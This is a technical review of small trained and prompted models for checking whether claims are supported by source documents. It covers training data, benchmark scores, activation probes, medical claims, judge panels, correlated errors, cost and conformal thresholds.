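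Each claim yields many examples, because its facts can be recombined into shorter claims. A claim with n facts has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or seven for three facts. If a document lacks support for one of three facts, it fails to support the four combinations that contain that fact but still supports the other three. The classifier is therefore trained on the same claim with different labels, depending on the document, and can't rely on the claim's wording.

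The second method uses human-written articles, which look more like the documents in real use. The developers divide an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. They then delete one sentence at a time from each part, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two parts of the article, which may support it less directly.

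The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. For two of the three original versions, the developers added 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. The original versions output a score from 0 to 1, with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, while the later 7B version outputs "Yes" or "No". In an example from Ollama, a service that distributes open models, the document describes students who meet in a library to study for final exams. The output is "Yes" for the claim that they are preparing for an exam and "No" for the claim that they are on vacation.

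Without the synthetic examples, the best original version fell from 74.7 to 59.9 on the first ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact. Tuning the cutoff separately for each dataset narrowed the gap from 14.8 points to 6 (75.1 against 69.1). More than half of the examples' apparent benefit therefore comes from making the model's scores work with a fixed cutoff, and the rest from helping it separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

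Three of the researchers labeled 80 of the training examples by hand and agreed on the right answers. The automatic training labels matched those answers in about 79% of cases, and the researchers' individual labels matched in 85% to 88%. Constructing the examples carefully seems to have mattered more than having clean labels. Classifiers trained on supporting and unsupporting documents that GPT-4 wrote on request, or on summaries into which it inserted errors, did much worse on held-out examples that required several sentences.

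### Scores beside larger models

The table compares the MiniCheck versions with larger models not trained for the task. It also includes FactCG, a classifier that Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on longer chains of facts. All scores are balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, without tuned cutoffs.

| Model | Parameters | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained to check facts* | | |
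| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 0.4B | 73.1 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 0.4B | 73.5 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 0.8B | 75.0 |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 0.4B | 75.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7B | 77.4 |
| *Prompted only* | | |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30B | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 75.9 |

The 0.8B MiniCheck slightly outperforms a 70B model, and the 7B version outperforms GPT-4o by 1.5 points. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports similar results on about 3,000 human-labeled claims from biographies, where the 0.8B MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 82.7, close to GPT-4o's 84.0. The untrained 11B model from the same Flan-T5 family scored 80.2, so training helped slightly more on these claims than a fourteenfold increase in size.

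Ye and colleagues cite the MiniCheck scores as evidence that accuracy grows with size, but the versions also use different base models, and the 7B version has its own training data. According to the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, Bespoke Labs generated that data with Llama 3.1 405B and selected it by a proprietary process. The leaderboard's maintainers credit this process, not the parameter count, for the model's first place at the time.

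The choice of base model can matter a lot even when size and training data stay the same. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on their synthetic examples. The Qwen version averaged 83.7 macro F1 on their six yes/no datasets. The Llama version averaged 77.5, below MiniCheck's 81.4. Training narrowed the gap between the two models from ten points to six.

### Longer chains of facts

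Lei and colleagues suspected that MiniCheck's training claims were too simple. They counted the connected relations in each claim and found that 71% of the claims from MiniCheck's second method had only one, compared with between 43% and 51% of the supported sentences that language models had written for RAGTruth.

To create harder examples, the researchers had GPT-4o turn a document into a graph of entities and relations. A program picked a chain of three or four relations, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that mentioned every entity in the chain. To make the claim unsupported, GPT-4o removed one of the relations from the document. The label comes from this procedure rather than a model's verdict, so mistakes in GPT-4o's judgment are less likely to end up in the training data. The researchers also converted existing question-and-answer pairs into claims. One is that the directors Scott Derrickson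 and Ed Wood had the same nationality, which a model can confirm only by finding both nationalities.

FactCG's well-known win over GPT-4o depends on cutoffs tuned on each dataset, which give it a score of 77.2. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it scores 75.6 and GPT-4o scores 75.9. At that fixed cutoff, the new data raised the DeBERTa version's score from 73.1 to 75.6 but made almost no difference to the RoBERTa and Flan-T5 versions.

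Lei and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers really connect the evidence. They took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of the document, and deleted enough evidence that the claim should no longer be supported. A classifier that had combined the sentences should change its verdict. If M is the classifier's score, θ the cutoff, D a document, c a claim and D⁻ the document after the deletion, their measure is

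$$\text{precision}_{\text{CoRe}}=\frac{\text{number of claims with } M(D,c)\ge\theta \text{ and } M(D^-,c)<\theta}{\text{number of claims with } M(D,c)\ge\theta}$$

After the deletion, the DeBERTa version of FactCG rejected 45% of the claims it had correctly accepted before, and the matching MiniCheck rejected 38%. Some documents may have contained other support that the annotators missed, but the result makes it doubtful that these classifiers verify every step. They can still score well on LLM-AggreFact because many of its claims don't need several steps.

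### Fine-tuning on medical claims

Kumar tested the same approach on medical claims in June 2026, with three open models of 3B to 7B parameters. He used QLoRA, a method that makes fine-tuning cheap. It compresses the model's weights to four bits each, leaves them unchanged, and trains a small correction to each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With the setting Kumar used, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

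Training each model on 1,008 examples from either SciFact or HealthVer cost about $0.35. The trained models then cost about $0.03 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o at early 2026 prices. The table gives macro F1 over three labels for every combination of training and test data. BioLinkBERT is a small biomedical classifier. GPT-4o received none of this training, so its scores depend only on the test set.

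| Model | SciFact, trained on SciFact | HealthVer, trained on SciFact | HealthVer, trained on HealthVer | SciFact, trained on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 85.6 |

When the training and test data come from the same dataset, all four small models beat GPT-4o. On SciFact, the lead is not statistically significant. Mistral was right and GPT-4o wrong on 48 claims, and the reverse was true on 40. On HealthVer, Mistral leads GPT-4o by 12 points. More training data would help further, since BioLinkBERT reached 81.9 after training on all 10,590 HealthVer examples.

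### The shortcut in SciFact

Kumar found that the SciFact results were inflated. In his version of the dataset, the evidence field holds only the sentences that annotators marked as relevant. Claims labeled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so the field is empty for them and filled for all others. A model can therefore identify these claims from the empty field alone. All the fine-tuned models had an F1 of 100 on this label, while GPT-4o, which sometimes answered from memory, had 82.3.

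The label scores show how much the shortcut matters. GPT-4o does better on the other two labels, "supports" and "refutes", which require reading, with an average F1 of 87.3 against Mistral's 82.6. One claim was that male prisoners are ten times as likely to harm themselves as female prisoners, but in the evidence, women had the higher risk. GPT-4o detected the reversal, while Mistral seems to have relied on the matching phrase "ten times". Chen and colleagues gave their models whole abstracts, so this shortcut probably did not affect their SciFact scores.

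In HealthVer, claims labeled as lacking enough information still come with related evidence, so the shortcut stops working. The four SciFact-trained models' F1 on this label fell from 100 to between 0.3 and 27.5. All four also had lower overall scores than GPT-4o, which had no such training.

After training on HealthVer, Mistral scored 69.3 on SciFact, 16 points below GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5 3B scored 37.9, only slightly better than guessing. Kumar describes transfer in this direction as robust, but that holds at best for Mistral. Kumar also doesn't report how the small models did on SciFact before any training, so it isn't clear that training on HealthVer helped them there.

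Size may matter more when a model is tested on data unlike its training data. Mistral 7B beats Phi-3-mini by 2 points or less when the training and test sets match, but by 8 to 10 points when they differ. The two models come from different families, so this is only weak evidence that size is the reason.

### Claims unlike the training data

The trained classifiers for general text show a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues tested them on FacTax-Benchmark, the collection of older news and dialogue summaries. The table leaves out Polytope, the small set with erratic scores. All five classifiers scored below 50 on it. The Qwen3 scores are for the full method with four criteria.

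| Model | LLM-AggreFact | FacTax-Benchmark without Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 0.4B (RoBERTa) | 73.5 | 63.4 |
| MiniCheck 0.4B (DeBERTa) | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| FactCG 0.4B | 75.6 | 69.3 |
| MiniCheck 0.8B | 75.0 | 69.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B | 77.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, prompted | 76.3 | 76.0 |

The MiniCheck versions are within 4.3 points of each other on LLM-AggreFact but 11 points apart on the older summaries. From LLM-AggreFact to the older summaries, the 7B version drops three points, the smaller classifiers drop five to ten, and the prompted 30B model drops almost none. A cutoff of 0.5 may be a poor fit for the older summaries, and the 7B version's different training data may have helped it. Still, a test on LLM-AggreFact alone would make the smallest classifiers look more dependable than they are.

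*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the paper behind ClearFacts, found that MiniCheck also struggles with claims that need several steps of reasoning, although similar training with harder examples helped the paper's own ClearCheck. Financial text is another weak point. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic financial claims raised the 7B MiniCheck's F1 on claims of the same kind from 67.3 to 86.4. The gains were smaller on two financial datasets from other researchers, from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7.

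Broader training data may reduce the problem. *Med-V1* (Comeau, Leaman and colleagues, 2026) trained 3B models on synthetic biomedical examples and tested them on five existing benchmarks. The models improved on their base versions by 27% to 71% and performed about as well as GPT-5. This is better evidence than a high score on one familiar dataset, though GPT-5 may not be hard to match here, since it did worse than GPT-4o on both of Kumar's datasets.

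### A classifier on internal activity

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train a classifier on its internal activity. As the model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. The model also computes attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on earlier tokens. A classifier can learn which patterns in this activity tend to accompany unsupported claims, so the model doesn't have to state a verdict. This could help small models that read a document adequately but answer badly.

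Singh, Paudel and Roy (May 2026) tried this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, using seven open models with 0.5B to 9B parameters. They had each model read a source and an answer, and took 18 kinds of measurement of its internal activity, including how much each part of the model attended to the source. They then trained classifiers on measurements from five datasets with 72,135 examples in total. The datasets included MedHallu, a set of genuine and invented answers to medical questions, but not LLM-AggreFact.

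The table shows balanced accuracy for LLM-AggreFact and AUC for MedHallu. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen invented answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Model that reads the text | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | MedHallu, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 99.0 |
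| Gemma 2 2B | 67.8 | 96.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.9 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 67.1 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.6 | 98.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.7 | 95.2 |

On LLM-AggreFact, all seven models score within 2.8 points of each other. The larger model in each family does better, but only by one or two points. Singh and colleagues emphasize that Llama 3 3B beat the 8B version on RAGTruth, but the difference in AUC was less than one point.

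Size also helps modestly on MedHallu, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have more biomedical knowledge. That is plausible, but the classifiers were trained on other examples from MedHallu, and all the scores are close to the maximum.

The design may hide some of the effect of size. One of the 18 measurements is the score from HHEM-2.1, a separate fact-checking model, and two others are simple comparisons of length and wording. These three are the same whichever model reads the text, so all seven classifiers share them. However, attention measurements had most of the weight in one of the component classifiers, so HHEM-2.1 is unlikely to explain the whole result.

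All seven classifiers score five to eight points below the 0.8B MiniCheck, although their training data included examples from both MiniCheck and ANLI. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to source length. They cut sources to 1,200 characters in training, but sources in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000, and some measurements reversed direction on these longer texts. They expect retraining to close most of the gap but had not yet tested this. For now, training the whole small model works better than reading the activity of an unchanged one.

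### Reading the strength of clinical evidence

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (June 2026), Tayebi Arasteh applied the idea to a different medical judgment, how strong the evidence for a clinical claim is. He ran 20,611 claims with evidence grades of "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low" through 22 open models from 0.6B to 70B parameters. The models saw only the claim, without the studies behind it. For each model, he trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the activations at the claim's last token. He also asked the models to state the grade.

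The table shows the results from the activations for four families with several sizes. The AUC is an average over the four grades.

| Model | AUC | Correct grade (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.4 | 47.1 |
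| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.7 | 49.1 |
| Med42 8B | 70.9 | 46.3 |
| Med42 70B | 72.8 | 46.8 |

The smallest model gives the best result. As model size increases, accuracy falls in the Qwen3 family up to 14B and changes little in the other families. The decline doesn't prove that larger models represent the strength of evidence less well. Larger models produce longer lists of activations, so a classifier trained on the same number of examples can overfit more easily.

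When prompted without examples, sixteen models gave usable answers. Their median accuracy was 22%, and the grades they stated had almost no correlation with the correct ones. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about the evidence but fail to express it.

However, the comparison favors the classifiers, which learned from 14,425 labeled claims, while the models had at most eight examples. About 96% of the graded claims also come from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh graded by their risk of bias relative to the other trials in the collection. A model can't know that ranking from a claim alone. Random guessing would get 25% of the test claims right, but always answering "low" would get 48.5% right, and most of the classifiers were less accurate than that. Their AUC still shows that they had learned something.

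They mostly learned vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters reached an AUC of 78.9, higher than classifiers using the activations of any of the 22 models, and adding the activations to it made it worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third, the average AUC from the activations dropped to 52.0, barely above guessing. Like the empty evidence field in SciFact, the wording predicted the label only within the data the classifier had trained on.

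## Using cheaper open models to check other models' output

Benchmark scores don't show how much work a fact-checker saves. In ordinary use most claims are supported, so even a good checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims and 500 of them (5%) are unsupported. A checker that is right about 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones catches 375 errors, misses 125, and wrongly flags 2,375 of the 9,500 supported claims. At 85%, it catches 425 errors and raises 1,425 false alarms.

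The table adds two checkers that also have a balanced accuracy of 75% but a different mix of false alarms and missed errors. It assumes a person spends two minutes on each flagged claim.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% right on both groups | 375 | 125 | 2,375 | 14% | 92 hours |
| 85% right on both groups | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% | 62 hours |
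| Catches 60% of errors, accepts 90% of supported claims | 300 | 200 | 950 | 24% | 42 hours |
| Catches 90% of errors, accepts 60% of supported claims | 450 | 50 | 3,800 | 11% | 142 hours |

The last two checkers would have the same leaderboard score, but one misses four times as many errors as the other and requires less than a third of the review time. Going from 75% to 85% also mainly saves review time, with 950 fewer false alarms and only 50 more errors caught. On the same assumptions, the 0.7-point gap between Qwen3 4B and the 30B model on LLM-AggreFact amounts to three or four more errors caught and 67 fewer false alarms.

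Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If π is the share of claims that are unsupported, p₀ the share of those that the checker catches and p₁ the share of supported claims that it accepts, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi p_0}{\pi p_0+(1-\pi)(1-p_1)}$$

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's FACTS benchmarks, compared an automated judge with human annotators on answers to questions about images. The judge flagged 78.3% of the contradictions and accepted 82.3% of the material without one. Of its flags, 63.4% were correct. Those figures imply that about 28% of the test items contained a contradiction. If only 5% did, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 19% of its flags would be correct.

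False alarms are a bigger problem when one rejected claim is enough to flag a whole answer. If a checker accepts 85% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would flag 96% of answers that contain 20 claims, all of them supported. It would have to accept 99% of supported claims to reduce that to 18%.

Whether flagged claims are worth reviewing depends on how much harm an error would do. With the 75% checker, a reviewer reads about seven flagged claims for each error found. If each review costs $1, reviewing them pays off when the average error would do more than about $7 of harm. One in 58 accepted claims is also wrong, so reviewing those too pays off only when the average error would do more than $58 of harm. For the 85% checker, the two limits are about $4 and $109. A checker is useful when the harm falls between its limits, and a more accurate checker is useful over a wider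 range.

### Passing some claims to a larger model

A common way to save money is to have a small model check everything and pass a share r of the claims to a large one. If the small model costs c_s per claim and the large one c_l, the average cost per claim is

$$C = c_s + r\,c_l$$

In 2024, LLM-AggreFact's maintainers warned that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. They estimated that checking the whole benchmark would cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model run on one's own machines. At those prices, having the small model check every claim and pass 10% to GPT-4 would cost $11. The 75% checker flags 27.5% of its claims, and sending all of those to GPT-4 would bring the total to $28.50.

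If only flagged claims go to the second model, it removes false alarms but can't recover errors the first model missed. A claim stays flagged only when both models object to it, so the pair never catches more errors than either model would alone. How much the second model helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that judged whether one text follows from another. The table applies that figure to a small model with 75% accuracy and a large one with 85%.

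| Design | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost (large model alone = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 375 | 2,375 | 1 |
| Large model alone | 425 | 1,425 | 100 |
| Two stages, independent errors | 319 | 356 | 28.5 |
| Two stages, errors correlated at 0.39 | 349 | 929 | 28.5 |

When errors are correlated, the two-stage system leaves more than twice as many false alarms as it would if they were independent. The reviewer still has only 1,278 flagged claims to check, compared with 1,850 from the large model alone, but the system misses 76 more errors. The reduction in review work may justify those extra misses for news summaries but not for drug doses.

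Another design sends the large model the claims that the small model is least sure about, whether the small model leans towards accepting or rejecting them. The large model can then catch some of the errors that the small model would have accepted. But suppose the small model accepts 125 of 500 errors and is confident about 75 of them. The large model never sees those 75, so even if it's perfect, the system can catch at most 425 errors. In general, if the small model confidently accepts a share m of the errors, the system's recall can't exceed 1 − m, however good the large model is.

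Agreement between several models is not a reliable sign that their verdict is right either. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, but on 29 of those (9.1%) they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the 29 verdicts may be defensible, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagree. Even so, a system that accepted every unanimous verdict would have sent none of them for review. The only way to find such errors is to review a random sample of the confidently accepted claims.

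### What checking costs in late 2026

The hundredfold price difference has shrunk. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared graders for a Japanese version of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. For each conversation, physicians listed things a good answer should do or errors it should avoid, and a grader model checks an answer for each one. This task is similar to grounded checking, though not quite the same. One grader's prompts averaged about 1,800 tokens.

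The researchers tested five models, some with more than one reasoning setting, on 997 of these decisions, which physicians had also made. The table gives macro F1 over the labels "met" and "not met". HealthBench uses the same measure to compare its graders with physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The prices are October 2026 list prices with the batch-processing discount.

| Grader | Macro F1 | Cost of 10,000 decisions |
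|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 85.1 | 1.5 hours on one GPU |
| Qwen3.8 27B, medium reasoning | 82.5 | 6.3 hours on one GPU |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | $58.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 84.6 | $8.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 82.4 | $22.60 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 79.5 | $11.10 |

Assuming a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2 an hour, a figure that is not from the study, Qwen, the open model, costs about $3 for 10,000 decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 19 times as much, and Gemini 3.8 Flash less than three times as much. A two-stage system would cost about $19 if Qwen sent 27.5% of the claims to Opus. These results give little reason to build one, because Opus was no more accurate than Qwen on this test.

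The open model is cheap only if the processor stays busy. Renting the processor around the clock costs $48 a day at the same rate, which would pay for about 57,000 decisions by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The open model is cheaper above that volume, up to the processor's capacity of roughly 157,000 decisions a day.

Human review usually costs far more than any of these models. At $30 an hour and two minutes per alarm, reading the 2,750 alarms from the 75% accurate checker costs $2,750. An 85% accurate checker would save $900 of that, many times the price of running Opus on every claim. When people read the alarms, a cheap checker that is noticeably less accurate therefore costs more overall. The model's price matters more when software acts on the verdicts directly, for example by deleting flagged sentences, or when nobody could afford to check the output otherwise.

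Hisada and colleagues note that all nine grader configurations had macro F1 scores above the agreement between two physicians, which was 75.6. But the graders were scored against final labels, which a group that included physicians settled after discussion. Against the same labels, the first physicians scored 85.8 and the second physicians 89.8, both above the best grader. These two scores are inflated because the physicians' own judgments helped determine the final labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models or the physicians grade better.

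The graders also did worse on the original English material. On 852 physician labels from HealthBench's public data, they scored between 66.7 and 67.4, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 72.8. Part of the drop probably comes from labels that nobody had reconciled. This suggests that a good grader can reach 85 on carefully reconciled labels, but that a hospital should not expect that score on its first attempt.

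### Errors that models share

A checker helps only if it notices mistakes that the first model did not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how often models fail in the same places. In its simplest form, their measure compares the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, with the share that independent models of the same accuracy would reach, c_exp:

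$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, κ is 0.5. The full version of κ also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

Nine open models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

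Accurate models also tend to resemble accurate judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. Similarity still correlated with the judge's scores, and in two families the correlation was stronger for small judges. It was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.42 for the 72B version, and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for the 70B version. For Gemma 2, it was 0.65 at both 9B and 27B. An ordinary accuracy score can miss this disadvantage of small checkers, because it appears only when the judge and the model that wrote the text have similar weaknesses.

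Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, and shared gaps in knowledge should matter less when the source document is in the prompt. However, errors were still clearly correlated in Kohli's test, which is closer to grounded checking because the text contains everything needed for the verdict.

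Choosing a checker from another company only partly helps. In Kohli's data, models from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The overlap evidently varies with the task, so a developer has to measure it for their own models and documents.

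### Panels of judges

If one small model is unreliable, several might correct each other's mistakes. Shared errors limit this too. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for a panel of ten open models, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

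In Kohli's tests, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, while Qwen3 32B alone was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In *SynthAVE*, however, the 21 judge configurations together beat every individual configuration, even though they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. A developer may also prefer a panel if they have no labeled data to identify the best judge. For small open judges, Laddha and colleagues found only a small gain from voting.

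*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FactArena, a system in which models judge which of two fact-checks is better. On 100 such pairs, one judge agreed with human experts 67% of the time, two judges 65%, three 69% and four 75%. The improvement with four judges probably comes from adding one good judge, not from the larger panel. Only the four-judge panel included o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that agreed with the experts 85% of the time on its own, compared with 67% to 72% for the other three members. The four-judge vote therefore matched the experts less often than o4-mini did alone.

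A better panel would give reliable judges more weight. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, does this without human labels. The method assumes that each item i has a hidden quality θ, and that judge j gives it a rating of at least k with probability

$$P(Y_{ij}\ge k)=\sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{j,k})$$

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The thresholds β describe the judge's strictness, and α describes how closely its ratings follow quality. A judge that rates at random gets an α near zero and hardly affects the result. The method estimates the qualities, α and β together from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best explain those ratings.

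Ahn tested 14 open and closed models as judges of summaries, dialogue and translations. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for seven of these judges and for a panel of five. The panel consists of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models.

| Judge | SummEval | Topical-Chat (dialogue) | WMT22 (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.566 | 0.704 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.550 | 0.655 | 0.421 |
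| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 0.531 | 0.700 | 0.417 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.427 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open) | 0.520 | 0.635 | 0.366 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.337 |
| Nemotron 120B (open) | 0.402 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| Five-judge panel, plain average | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
| Five-judge panel, AGORA weights | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |

Weighting helps, but Gemma 4 31B, which is not in the panel, does about as well alone as the weighted panel of five. It also beats the three closed models on all three datasets, and much larger open models do worse. The table is weaker evidence about fact-checking than about judging in general, because the ratings measure general quality and factual consistency is only one of the four qualities in the SummEval average.

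When Ahn used human labels to help choose the five best judges, the weighted panel beat Gemma alone by 0.015 to 0.046. The estimated weights correlated fairly well with the judges' real quality (0.65 to 0.82). However, the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once quality is known. If most of the panel misses the same kind of error, the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and give less weight to the judge that caught it.

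Even well-funded benchmarks sometimes use only one judge. One test in the FACTS suite compares models' replies to factual questions with known answers. Cheng and colleagues tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4 as judges for it, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the tested models in the same order, and kept only that judge for simplicity. They still average three of its verdicts for each reply. Another part of the suite, which tests web search, uses the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash as its judge. Using one judge is sensible for a ranking, because a judge that is slightly too strict with every model leaves the order unchanged. However, a user who checks individual claims is affected by every wrong verdict.

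### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A developer can also keep one checker and choose its cutoff more carefully. Conformal filtering sets the cutoff so that a chosen share of answers, say 90%, contains no false claims after filtering. It needs a calibration set of answers in which someone has labeled every claim. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all the false claims. It then sorts these cutoffs and picks one near the top. With n answers and a tolerated error rate α, it picks the cutoff in position

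$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the lowest. For 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th. If new answers come from the same source as the calibration set, the probability that a filtered answer is free of false claims is at least 90%. The guarantee holds on average over many answers, not for each one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested how much the scoring model's size matters when checking another model's output. On biographies based on Wikipedia, larger Llama models kept more of the true claims, SmolLM2 models did not consistently benefit from size, and larger Qwen3 models did worse. In a further comparison on biographies, mathematics and search questions, Qwen3 0.6B was about as likely as the 32B version to keep enough correct information to answer the question.

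A 184M-parameter entailment classifier matched or beat the language models as a scorer on the biographies. The researchers describe it as over 100 times cheaper to run than gpt-oss 20B, an open OpenAI model. Their estimates for a single pass make it about 29 times cheaper, so the larger figure may include the five answers they averaged for each language-model score.

The guarantee failed, especially on mathematics, when Yi Chen and colleagues calibrated the cutoff on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from smaller models. It also failed when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guaranteed rate, but the filter then left many answers empty. An empty answer counts as free of errors, so a filter can meet the guarantee by deleting every claim. Anyone who uses such a filter should report how many true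 claims survive alongside the error rate.

### When an open model is the better choice

At low volumes, cost is the weakest reason to use an open model as a checker, since cheap closed models now do the same work for under a tenth of a cent per decision. Privacy is a stronger reason, because a hospital that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' notes to another company. The hospital loses this advantage if it rents the open model through an outside service.

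Downloaded weights also stay the same until their owner replaces them. A cutoff or an error rate measured in January still applies to the same model in June, whereas the maker of a closed model can change or withdraw a version. Hisada and colleagues preferred a model they could run locally as their main grader, partly so that others could reproduce the results. A model with fixed weights can still give different verdicts on the same input. In three runs of Qwen3.8 27B on the same decisions, any two runs disagreed on 6% to 8% of them, because the settings allowed some randomness in the answers. A developer can reduce the disagreement by turning the randomness off.

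The main disadvantage of small open models is that their flags can be less informative. The 8B medical model tested on MedFact usually failed to locate the error in the faulty texts it flagged, while most larger models, including open ones, usually found it. A reviewer who is directed to the wrong sentence may dismiss a correct flag. Some small models also flag almost everything, which gives them high recall but makes their flags useless.

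Results also vary by subject, which an average doesn't show. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much closer to GPT-5 on council meetings than on interviews, and small trained classifiers did worse on older news summaries than on LLM-AggreFact. Closed models can have weak spots too, so developers should base their choice on a test with their own material.

### Testing a checker on one's own data

Recall is the hardest quantity to measure because the errors the checker misses are mixed in with thousands of claims it accepts. If 5% of claims are unsupported, labeling 2,000 random claims yields only about 100 errors, so a recall estimate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

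Sampling flagged and accepted claims separately reduces the labeling needed to estimate a checker's recall. Suppose the checker flags 2,750 of 10,000 claims. Reviewers label 300 of the flagged claims and find 41 errors, which implies about 375 errors among all the flagged claims. They also label 600 accepted claims and find 10 errors, which implies about 120 among all 7,250 accepted claims. The estimated recall is about 76%. But 10 errors in 600 are compatible with 66 to 220 errors among all the accepted claims, so the true recall could be between 63% and 85%. Labeling more accepted claims narrows this range most.

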